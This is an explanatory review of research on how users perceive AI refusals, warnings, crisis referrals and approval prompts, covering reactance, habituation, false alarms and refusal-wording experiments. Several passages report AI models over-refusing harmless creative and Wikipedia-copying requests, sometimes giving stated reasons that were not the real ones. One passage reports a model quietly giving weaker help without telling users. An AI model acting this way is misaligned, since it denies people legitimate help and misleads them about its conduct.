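# How people perceive and respond to AI warnings and refusals

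## The safety measures users meet and how reactions are measured

A guardrail is any rule, training or filter that limits what an AI system does for a user, together with the message the user sees. Chatbots decline requests, warn that they can be wrong, refer people in distress to crisis lines and, when they work as agents, ask permission before acting. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine study how these messages make people feel, what people come to believe about the system, and what they do in response.

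AI models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, October 2026) tested how well AI models design interactive stories, in which the audience influences the plot. OpenAI's image generator, GPT image 2, refused to draw a game map of an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocked four other prompts (two puzzles, a set of game rules and a storyline) as "violative cyber content", and the label stayed the same over several attempts.

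Over-refusal is partly a choice by the developer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the model's classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) to be cautious, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on how often the classifiers blocked requests by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Estimates of how often people meet over-refusals may therefore be out of date within months, though their reactions probably change more slowly.

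### The five measures

A refusal withholds help that could do damage. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists large cyberattacks and bioweapons as misuse the company fears. When classifiers block a request to a Fable model, the request usually goes to a less capable model and the user sees a notice of the switch, but some requests get no answer. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so text that somebody else wrote can cause a block. Developers who build on these models receive a category and a short explanation, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, benign security work can trigger the same explanation.

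Models can refuse a request fully or in part. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies by what the models delivered, whatever the replies claimed to be doing. The models did everything the user asked (full compliance) in 17% of cases and did not comply in 77%. In another 2%, a filter returned an error in place of a reply. The remaining 4% were partial compliance, which in studies of users usually means a reply that gives general information but leaves out the actionable detail, without an explicit refusal. About 39% of the refusals that Li and colleagues coded came with real help on a safer version of the task, and another research team might well have coded some of those as partial compliance. Two studies that compare "refusal" with "partial compliance" may therefore be comparing slightly different things.

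Warnings and disclaimers leave the answer in place but are meant to change how people use it. A warning is about a particular answer or danger, while a disclaimer is a standing or repeated statement of the system's limits, such as "AI can make mistakes." The goal of both is to reduce over-reliance, which means acting on wrong output.

Disclosure is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a person. It is meant to prevent deception and, in companionship apps, attachment based on the mistaken belief that the AI is a person.

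Referral sends the user to human help, most often a crisis line. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to make a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply, and nearly all of those referrals named a specific service. The chatbots responded differently when the scripted user declined. The least persistent almost always dropped the subject at once, while the most persistent was usually still recommending outside help after ten rejections.

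AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An approval prompt asks a person for permission before the agent takes an action. It is meant to let the person stop a mistaken or unwanted action, which works only if they read it. The obvious threat is habituation, in which people respond less to a message after seeing it many times.

Some guardrails show no message. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and later reported that the company had apologized and decided to make the restriction visible. Studies of reactions almost inevitably miss this kind of measure, because users see only a poorer answer and have no reason to connect it with a safety rule.

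### Refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge

A chatbot may decline to answer because the answer could do harm or because it does not have the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, covers both cases by defining abstention as the refusal to answer a query for any reason. This definition suits engineers who want to know when a model declines, but it is less suited to research on users, who may take "I don't know" as a fact about the chatbot and "that would be harmful" as a comment about themselves.

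The benchmark of interactive stories groups safety refusals and other refusals under a single heading. Besides the cyber blocks, Koenitz and colleagues describe models that declined to write about a game character's childhood fear of bananas on the grounds that they would be making things up, a reason unrelated to safety. The researchers got their answers by telling the models to act as a narrative designer who invents content.

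Refusal counts can mislead for the same reason. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia articles on contested topics, and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. In the first run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, however, 103 of the 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Others cited events later than the model's training data, or copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying. When the team later shortened the articles, the model still refused some of them as too long, so a stated reason is not always the real one. The team kept these remaining cases in its totals. Treating the totals as a measure of political censorship would be reading too much into them.

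By contrast, most refusals of plainly harmful prompts appealed to ethics. Li and colleagues found that 70% treated the request itself as wrong, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and only 1% claimed a lack of ability. They suspect that moral refusals can shame or provoke people. Psychologists would expect some reactance, the anger and counter-argument that arise when people feel a freedom is under threat. However, Li and colleagues analysed only the models' replies and did not ask users how those replies made them feel.

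### Feelings, beliefs and behaviour

Feelings about a message include frustration, relief and the sense of being judged. Beliefs concern whether the system is accurate, honest or worth trusting. Behaviour is what the person does, such as leaving, rewording the request, checking an answer, calling a helpline or denying an agent permission. Heeding a warning means following its advice.

A safety measure can do well on one of these and badly on another, and referral is the clearest case. Nepal and colleagues note that efforts to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but have not, on average, changed whether they seek help. Only a minority of people who see crisis-line details while searching online about suicide then call. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects descriptions from users who found scripted crisis messages unpleasant or arbitrary, and from some who felt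 rejected. So one person could think better of helplines after a referral, feel hurt by it and never call, and an evaluation that checks only whether the chatbot gave the number would still record a success.

Users' bad feelings do not always mean a guardrail has failed, either. A guardrail that refuses a request for working malware has worked as intended, even if the user leaves angry.

A disclaimer can fail without annoying anyone if it raises trust in the AI instead of lowering it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small survey in which some people read a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty. One respondent said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, and felt more confident as a result. Todkar drew this from written comments and does not say how many people reacted this way, so it shows little more than that the reaction exists.

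Even behavioural measures need interpreting. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to measure whether people sent another message after a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who kept retrying the same request. A company that counts messages would record those retries as engagement. Reliance is also easy to misread. It is appropriate when people follow correct output and reject incorrect output, so a warning that makes them distrust everything has not helped them much.

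Many studies measure feelings and beliefs together. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how chatbots refuse requests, asked participants about satisfaction, frustration, helpfulness, transparency and willingness to use the system again. The answers were correlated. For example, satisfied participants also tended to find the chatbot helpful and transparent, so several scales may have measured one general impression. Participants' stated willingness to use the system again also may not match what they would actually do.

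### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies use rating scales. Todkar, for example, asked 52 people to rate their trust in short advisory texts from 1 ("No trust") to 5 ("Complete trust"), and to rate on a similar scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Such scales are easy to use and compare, but they depend on people judging their own reactions accurately. Todkar's results give reason to doubt that people always can, since participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer.

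Texts with a disclaimer in bold at the end averaged 3.40, which was 0.28 higher than the other group's average of 3.12. Researchers often judge the size of such a gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. The standard deviations were 1.14 and 1.39, which combine to about 1.28, so *d* = 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 0.22. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rating picked at random from the bold group would be higher than one from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the disclaimer had no effect.

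A gap that small can easily arise by chance. The calculation above also treats every rating as if it came from a different person, when each participant rated several texts. Todkar used a model that accounted for this and found no statistically significant effect of placement, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of the size observed. Many papers instead report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the GPT-3.5 conversations above, Kireyev estimated that a refusal raised the share of users who continued by 8.2 percentage points, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. That range includes zero, so refusals there may have encouraged people to continue, discouraged them or made no difference.

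When researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, groups of a reasonable size should differ in little else, so a gap in their responses is probably due to the message. Refusals are hard to assign this way. To compare refusing with answering, a company would have to answer some risky requests on purpose, as Kireyev points out, and firms that rent a model from another company cannot alter its refusals at all. Kireyev instead looked for nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, which happens because models produce their replies partly at random. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, the share of people who sent another message was 3 to 17 percentage points lower after a refusal. The models are old, and the method assumes that people who wrote nearly identical prompts were otherwise alike, but it comes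 closer to an experiment than most analyses of real use.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. It guards against searching through many comparisons and presenting whichever looks interesting. Todkar crossed three subjects with four disclaimer placements and two writing styles and took three ratings of each text, so chance patterns could easily appear. One such difference is too small to support Todkar's reading of it as "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking banners. AI texts with a disclaimer at the top scored 3.11 for influence, against 3.12 for those with no disclaimer.

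### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with ratings can isolate how a few words affect feelings and beliefs, but participants usually see the words only once and have nothing at stake. Experiments in which people act on the AI's output come closer to measuring behaviour, though the researcher still sets the task. Logs, votes and records of approval prompts capture real use on a large scale, but they rarely show why someone left or clicked "allow". Reviews and public protests prove that a grievance exists but are weak evidence of how common it is, because satisfied users rarely write in. Interviews are the best source on what a refusal meant to someone in distress, but they cannot establish how many people feel the same or what would have happened under a different message. Audits such as those by Li and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues involve no users, so they establish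 only what people are likely to be shown.

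## Reactance, habituation and false alarms in earlier warning research

Studies of AI refusals and warnings take much of their theory from older research on health campaigns and computer security. In that research, messages with sound advice often failed because some readers resented being told what to do, some had seen the message so often that they no longer paid attention to it, and some had learned from false alarms not to believe it.

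### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm published his theory of reactance in 1966. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) review the research since then and describe how reactance develops. People first have a freedom, meaning something they know they can do and feel capable of doing. Something then threatens that freedom or takes it away. An attempt at persuasion can be a threat, and so can a favour that someone feels pressed to return. An outright ban eliminates the freedom. People then feel reactance, an unpleasant arousal that drives them to get the freedom back. Brehm expected it to be stronger when the threat is severe and when the person has no other way to meet the same need. Experiments support the prediction about severity, but few have tested the one about alternatives.

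In the last step, people try to restore the freedom. They can do this directly by doing what the message forbids, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also act indirectly, for example by encouraging friends to drink, or relieve the discomfort by attacking whoever made the threat. The forbidden thing often becomes more attractive too. If none of this works, people may give up and enter a state that resembles learned helplessness.

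Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from its effects. This made the theory hard to test, because people who did not rebel might have felt no reactance or might have had no way to act on it. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance. The model that best fit their data treated it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and most later studies have measured both with rating scales. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, is typical. Participants rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them, and how unfavourable, negative or bad their thoughts were while watching. The researchers averaged all seven ratings.

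The trial measured perceived threat separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." An insult or a poor argument can also cause anger and negative thoughts, so a study of chatbot refusals that measures only anger cannot distinguish reactance from ordinary disappointment.

A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains supported Dillard and Shen's model. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Rains also recommended treating perceived threat as the cause of the anger and negative thoughts. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) cites more recent meta-analyses that link perceived threat to anger, negative thoughts and resistance. The link from threat to anger is therefore fairly well established, but this doesn't mean that most angry people will do the opposite of what a message asks.

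Wording affects how threatening a message seems. Researchers usually compare controlling words such as "must" and "should" with softer ones such as "perhaps" and "maybe". In a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, college students drank more after strongly worded messages against alcohol than after mild ones. Messages about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when they offered a choice between sunscreen and protective clothing than when they suggested only one. Adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request can also reduce reactance and make people more likely to agree. However, Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such a reminder may do nothing, or backfire, when it is very short or the rest of the message is already gentle.

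Explanations also helped in *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings. Participants reported more negative thoughts (2.83 against 2.44) and more anger (1.77 against 1.49) when the change came without a clear justification. Based on the standard deviations in the paper, these differences are small to moderate (Cohen's *d* of about 0.4 and 0.3). The wording of the message also affected responses, especially perceived threat.

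Some people may be much more prone to reactance than others. In a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccination, a message that called the vaccine mandatory caused more reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only among people who had scored high on a reactance questionnaire. Psychologists disagree about whether such questionnaires measure a stable trait or mostly a tendency to feel bad. If the trait is real, most people could stay calm after a refusal while a few get very angry, and the average reaction would not show this difference.

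### From noticing a warning to heeding it

People can show reactance to a warning only if they have read it. The warning researcher Michael Wogalter developed a model of the stages a warning must pass through before it changes behaviour. In simplified form, people must notice the warning, understand it, believe it and be motivated enough to act on it. *Usable Security Warnings*, a set of university course slides, presents the model as a way to identify why a particular warning is ineffective. The remedy depends on the reason, since larger type may help people who overlooked a warning but will do little for people who read it and thought it was wrong.

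People do not always go through the stages in order. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which researchers from Google and the University of Pennsylvania used graphics to steer people towards the safest option in a browser warning. Many more people took that option, but few understood the danger or which data were at risk. The researchers were disappointed because they considered comprehension more important.

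Steering users toward one choice works when that choice is safest for nearly everyone, as when a browser detects a site that spreads malware. It is less useful for a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, because there is no safe button to highlight and readers have to work out for themselves which statements to check.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

Much of the best evidence on whether people heed warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined responses to 25.4 million security warnings among Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data. Their main measure was the clickthrough rate, the percentage of warnings that users bypassed.

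| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt found that users heeded most warnings of five of the six kinds they studied. In earlier laboratory studies, participants ignored warnings much more often. In one of them, 80% of participants clicked through an SSL warning similar to Firefox's, but 46% of participants in that study later said they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to these effects of the laboratory setting, which could also affect experiments on AI warnings.

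The large gap between the two SSL warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox's design may have been more persuasive, but the same behaviour also produced different bypass rates in the two browsers. Firefox remembered a decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox this user has bypassed one warning out of two (50%), and in Chrome nine out of ten (90%). Chrome also allowed no bypass on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study left those warnings out. Their exclusion alone could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. A company that compared two chatbots by the share of warnings their users ignore could easily mistake a difference in how warnings are shown or counted for a difference in how persuasive they are.

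Extra clicks did not seem to deter people. Bypassing a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users did it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as often as necessary. They did not randomly assign people to the designs, so differences between the two browsers' users could also explain the result.

Chrome users showed signs of fatigue with the most common SSL error, an untrusted certificate issuer. They clicked through 82% of those warnings, compared with 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. They clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, but took 2.7 seconds to reach the same share for expired certificates. Surprise may also explain the difference, since a site with an expired certificate has usually worked before.

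Technical knowledge did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a rough sign of technical skill, an assumption they did not check. Skilled users might be overconfident or better at recognizing false alarms.

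People also weigh a warning against what they already believe about a site. The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11% to 25% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt think the rate depended on which sites triggered the warning, because Chrome blocked even a well-known site if it loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, and users might trust the site more than the browser. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later examined how browsing history affected people's willingness to heed the same warning.

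### Repeated exposure

Habituation can start almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people security warnings repeatedly while measuring their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped dramatically after the second exposure, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduced in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. In an earlier brain-scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity declined for both warnings and pictures of ordinary software, but more steeply for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from the way the brain works rather than from laziness or carelessness.

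Anderson and colleagues also tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time, and found that people habituated to it more slowly. But brain activity does not establish how people behave, since a person can glance at a familiar warning and still obey it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment outside the laboratory. Students installed and ranked apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. About half of the students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw designs that varied, some of them animated. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who saw the fixed design rejected 55%,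 while those who saw varied designs rejected 76%.

In the study's statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of heeding (the chance of heeding divided by the chance of not heeding) by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Over the roughly 71 warnings the average student saw, the odds would fall by about 85% with the fixed design and 57% with the changing one.

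A day or more without warnings seemed to about double the odds that people would heed one, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, and the result would narrowly miss significance in the more usual two-sided test. In a separate five-day experiment with 15 people, brain scans and eye tracking also showed partial recovery overnight. Changing the warnings' design did not improve recovery in either experiment.

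People may heed warnings less often in everyday life than the students did in this study. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky, and knew that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The analysis also left out 32 of the 134 students, who had dropped out in roughly the first week. This matters less for the comparison between the two designs, since both groups worked under the same rules.

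Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a single session is enough to study habituation. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that the pattern held across a working week, and called single-session studies valid proxies for longer ones. The 2018 paper objected that such studies show people unrealistically many warnings in a short time and cannot measure recovery. One session can probably establish that attention declines, but it is a poor guide to how many people will still heed a warning after a month of normal use.

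### A formal definition of the habituation effect

The fall in heeding over three weeks may be due partly to the students growing tired of reviewing apps, and not only to the warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives definitions that separate these two causes. The paper is about algorithms that advise doctors and other decision-makers, but the same reasoning applies to a repeated message.

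Consider how people behave at some time *t*, such as their twentieth conversation with a chatbot, under three different histories. Let *E*ₜ be the average outcome if they have seen the message every time, *F*ₜ the average if they are seeing it for the first time, and *N*ₜ the average if they have never seen it. Then:

- the total effect is τₜ = *E*ₜ − *N*ₜ;
- the immediate effect, without earlier exposure, is δₜ = *F*ₜ − *N*ₜ;
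- the habituation effect, the change that earlier exposure causes, is Δₜ = *E*ₜ − *F*ₜ.

Adding the last two gives τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ. Nobody can have all three histories, so researchers randomly assign each person to one and compare the group averages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in their twentieth conversation with a chatbot, people who never see a disclaimer catch 40% of its errors, people who see one for the first time catch 60%, and people who have seen one every time catch 45%. The immediate effect is +20 percentage points and the habituation effect is −15, so the total effect is +5.

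At the first exposure nobody has seen the message before, so *E*₁ and *F*₁ are equal and Δ₁ is zero by definition. A study that shows each participant a disclaimer once can therefore measure only the immediate effect. In the example, it might report a gain of 20 points for a disclaimer that improved regular users' results by 5.

Repeating the message and comparing the last response with the first does not solve the problem, because the total effect can change for two reasons:

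τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

The bracketed term is the change in how people would respond to a first exposure, perhaps because they have become more tired or more skilled. To separate this change from habituation, researchers need a group that first sees the message at time *t*. A single session could include such a group, but it would capture only the habituation that develops within about an hour, without the days of rest and repeated exposure that regular users have.

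The app experiment had no group that started late, so the 32-point fall with the fixed design may reflect other changes as well as habituation. The 21-point difference between the two designs at the end is more reliable because the researchers assigned the designs at random.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend that trials stagger the times at which people start and stop receiving assistance, and include some people who always receive it and some who never do. Few trials come close to this design, and only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure at all.

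Wang and Baiocchi's "habituation effect" is broader than the psychological term. It covers any change caused by earlier exposure, and it is positive if people learn to use the message better. It may be negative because people have begun to ignore an algorithm's advice or because they have begun to follow it blindly. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

### False alarms

People have good reason to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

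| | Requests | Stopped | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 | 9,707 |

The filter makes the right decision about 98% of the time, but 198 of the 293 requests it stops (68%) are harmless. If each request comes from a different person, about two in three people it refuses meant no harm.

The result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If they made up 10% of the total, only 16% of refusals would be mistakes, while at 0.1% the figure would be 95%. Catching more harmful requests barely helps, because even if the filter stopped all 100, 66% of its refusals would still be mistakes. Cutting the error rate for harmless requests from 2% to 1% would reduce the share of mistaken refusals to 51%, and reducing that share to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.1%.

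Regular users are also likely to encounter a false alarm eventually. If each harmless request independently had a 2% chance of refusal, someone who sent 50 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal. In practice the errors will cluster among certain users, so a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who tests security may see many, while someone who asks for recipes may see none.

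Wang and Baiocchi use a simple model to show how such errors could reduce people's willingness to follow an algorithm. Each time people see a wrong recommendation, they become a little less likely to agree with the next one. In the long run, the drop in agreement equals the algorithm's error rate multiplied by a number for how strongly people react to errors. If that number is 0.2, as they assume in one of their simulations, agreement falls by 1 percentage point for an algorithm that is wrong 5% of the time. If the same model applied to the refusals above, which are wrong 68% of the time, agreement would fall by about 14 points.

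The model is only an illustration. It assumes that people quickly find out whether the algorithm was right, which is unrealistic for many warnings. Someone who leaves a suspicious website, for example, may never learn whether it was dangerous. But people usually know whether they meant any harm by a request, so they can recognize an over-refusal at once.

### What to expect from AI messages

If reactance theory applies to chatbots, a refusal should cause more anger than a warning on the same subject, because a warning still lets people choose. Commands and moral criticism should increase the anger, while an explanation or a choice of alternatives should reduce it. The reaction should be strongest among people who expected an answer, for example because the chatbot answered the same question last week. People who are refused can try to restore their freedom by rewording the request, switching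 to another chatbot or complaining to others about the first one.

Habituation should be most serious for messages that look the same every time. After a few exposures, people may pay much less attention to a disclaimer that appears under every answer or an approval prompt that appears dozens of times a day. Varying the design should slow this decline but not stop it. Showing the message less often may work better, since fewer exposures cause less habituation and give attention time to recover.

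The effect of repeated refusals is less clear. Habituation would make each one matter less, but Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which people who are still angry about one threat to their freedom become more sensitive to the next. They also note that people tend to be more motivated to restore a freedom when this seems moderately difficult than when it seems impossible. A chatbot that sometimes complies after a few attempts could therefore encourage more persistence than one that never does.

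The findings of the browser studies may not apply to conversations. A browser warning fills the screen and stops what the user is doing, whereas a chatbot's caution may be one sentence in a long answer, in the same typeface as the rest, so people could easily miss it. On the other hand, chatbots vary their wording between replies, which might slow habituation. The evidence for polymorphic warnings comes largely from changes in colour, symbols and movement, so it is uncertain whether changing only the words would be enough.

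Browser warnings and AI refusals also often protect different people. A browser warns users about a danger to themselves, so those who believe the warning have a selfish reason to heed it. Many refusals are meant to protect somebody else, so a user who understands and believes the explanation may still want the answer.

Conversation also makes the message more personal. A browser offers a button to leave and perhaps another to proceed, but users can argue with a chatbot and may take its reply as a judgement of their character. Tone matters too. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) found in *Polite But Boring?* that blunt advice from a chatbot caused more reactance than polite advice.

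Finally, a chatbot may adapt to the person using it. Wang and Baiocchi assume in their definitions that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and recommends a single decision, and they note that large language models violate both assumptions. If a chatbot changes its warnings in response to what a user has said, two people in the same experimental group may see quite different messages by their twentieth conversation.

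## Experiments in which people rate refusals

Reactance theory predicts that a bare refusal will annoy people more than one that comes with a reason or an alternative. The simplest way to test this is to ask people to rate refusals.

### Refusals with and without a reason

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a chatbot to deny a request: a brief denial with no reason, which served as the baseline, and styles called factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests beyond the chatbot's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that its policies rule out. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

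These results fit the theory, but the baseline denials were short as well as unexplained, and participants may have disliked the shortness. Wester and colleagues also compared denials only with one another, so researchers still need ratings of replies that answer the question to find out how much of the annoyance better wording removes.

### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues compared refusals with full answers and varied the reason for asking. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

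The questions sound harmless on their own, and only the accompanying motive makes them benign or malicious. For a question about how to create fire without matches, participants read either that they were preparing for a camping trip or that they were planning something illegal in a remote area and might need to burn the evidence. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the questions and motives, and six people judged whether each pairing of a question with a motive was benign or malicious. The researchers kept a question only if at least five of the six agreed about each motive. Of the 280 questions judged, 45 passed, and the researchers used 20 of those in the experiment.

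GPT-4o also wrote five replies to each question:

- A direct refusal declines in a few words, such as "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general information without specific guidance, and does not mention refusing.
- Full compliance answers the question completely.

Each participant used four simulated chatbots, one for each type of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, participants chose two topics from a list of five, then saw one question with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered every benign question and gave some form of refusal to every malicious one. For the others, the chatbots did the reverse. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and one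 example of each kind of refusal. (Partial compliance counts as a refusal here.)

Participants rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7. The regression coefficients in the paper imply these averages:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
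| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance was rated closest to a full answer on every scale. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than 50% in negative perceptions compared with direct refusals, where the percentage refers to the gap from a full answer. For satisfaction, direct refusals scored 3.45 points below full answers and partial compliance scored 1.41 points below, a 59% smaller gap. The frustration score itself was about a third lower for partial compliance than for direct refusals.

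Giving a reason helped too, but much less. Explained refusals scored 0.77 points higher than direct ones for satisfaction and 1.53 points higher for transparency. Redirection did about as well as explanation overall, but worse for transparency. It did less well than the earlier study's results for the diverting style might suggest.

Partial compliance might have scored well because it gave some information or because it did not include an explicit refusal. Redirection does include one, so comparing the two could help separate these explanations if redirection also gave information. In the researchers' example, however, the chatbot only offers to suggest some general resources. Li and colleagues' classification of refusals distinguishes replies that only propose another topic from replies that provide substantive alternative content. If most redirections in the experiment were only proposals,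 they differed from partial compliance in both respects, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings which difference mattered.

The experiment is also a limited test of reactance. A single frustration item asked about feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed, so a high score could reflect either reactance or disappointment. Another item asked whether participants felt bothered, hurt or distressed. Direct refusals averaged 3.46 on this item, below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.15 for frustration. Participants apparently felt more blocked than hurt, which might be expected since they had no personal stake in the answer.

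### The role of motive

Zheng and colleagues report that motive had a negligible effect on ratings. They measure this with η² (eta squared), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with a factor. When participants rated how ethically appropriate a reply was, the type of reply accounted for 21.9% of the variation and the motive for 0.04%. A malicious motive raised the average rating by 0.07 points.

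An average can hide differences that cancel out, and here it did. Another regression in the paper, combined with the overall averages, makes it possible to work out the scores for each motive:

| Reply | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
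| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When the user's motive was malicious, participants rated full answers about 0.3 points less appropriate and the four kinds of refusal about 0.45 points more appropriate on average. The difference was largest for direct refusals, at one point. Participants therefore took motive into account, but the type of reply affected their ratings far more.

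Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people reacted more negatively to refusals when their motive was malicious, but the averages do not support this. People were less satisfied with direct and explained refusals when their motive was benign, and equally satisfied with partial compliance under either motive. The researchers relied on the regression's interaction terms, which are meant to measure whether the effect of a reply depends on the motive. But the regression also included a term for whether the reply suited the motive, which is completely determined by the reply and the motive. The interaction terms therefore mean little on their own, and only the sums of the terms are reliable.

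This affects the paper's main advice, to concentrate on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent. For users with a benign motive, replacing a direct refusal with partial compliance raised satisfaction by about 2.4 points. A full answer, which a chatbot could give if it recognized the benign motive, raised it by another 1.6 points, a smaller but still substantial gain.

The strongest predictor of satisfaction in the paper was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. But participants rated this match at the same time as their satisfaction, and someone pleased with a reply would tend to rate both highly. The researchers did not vary expectations, so they cannot tell whether meeting expectations makes people more satisfied.

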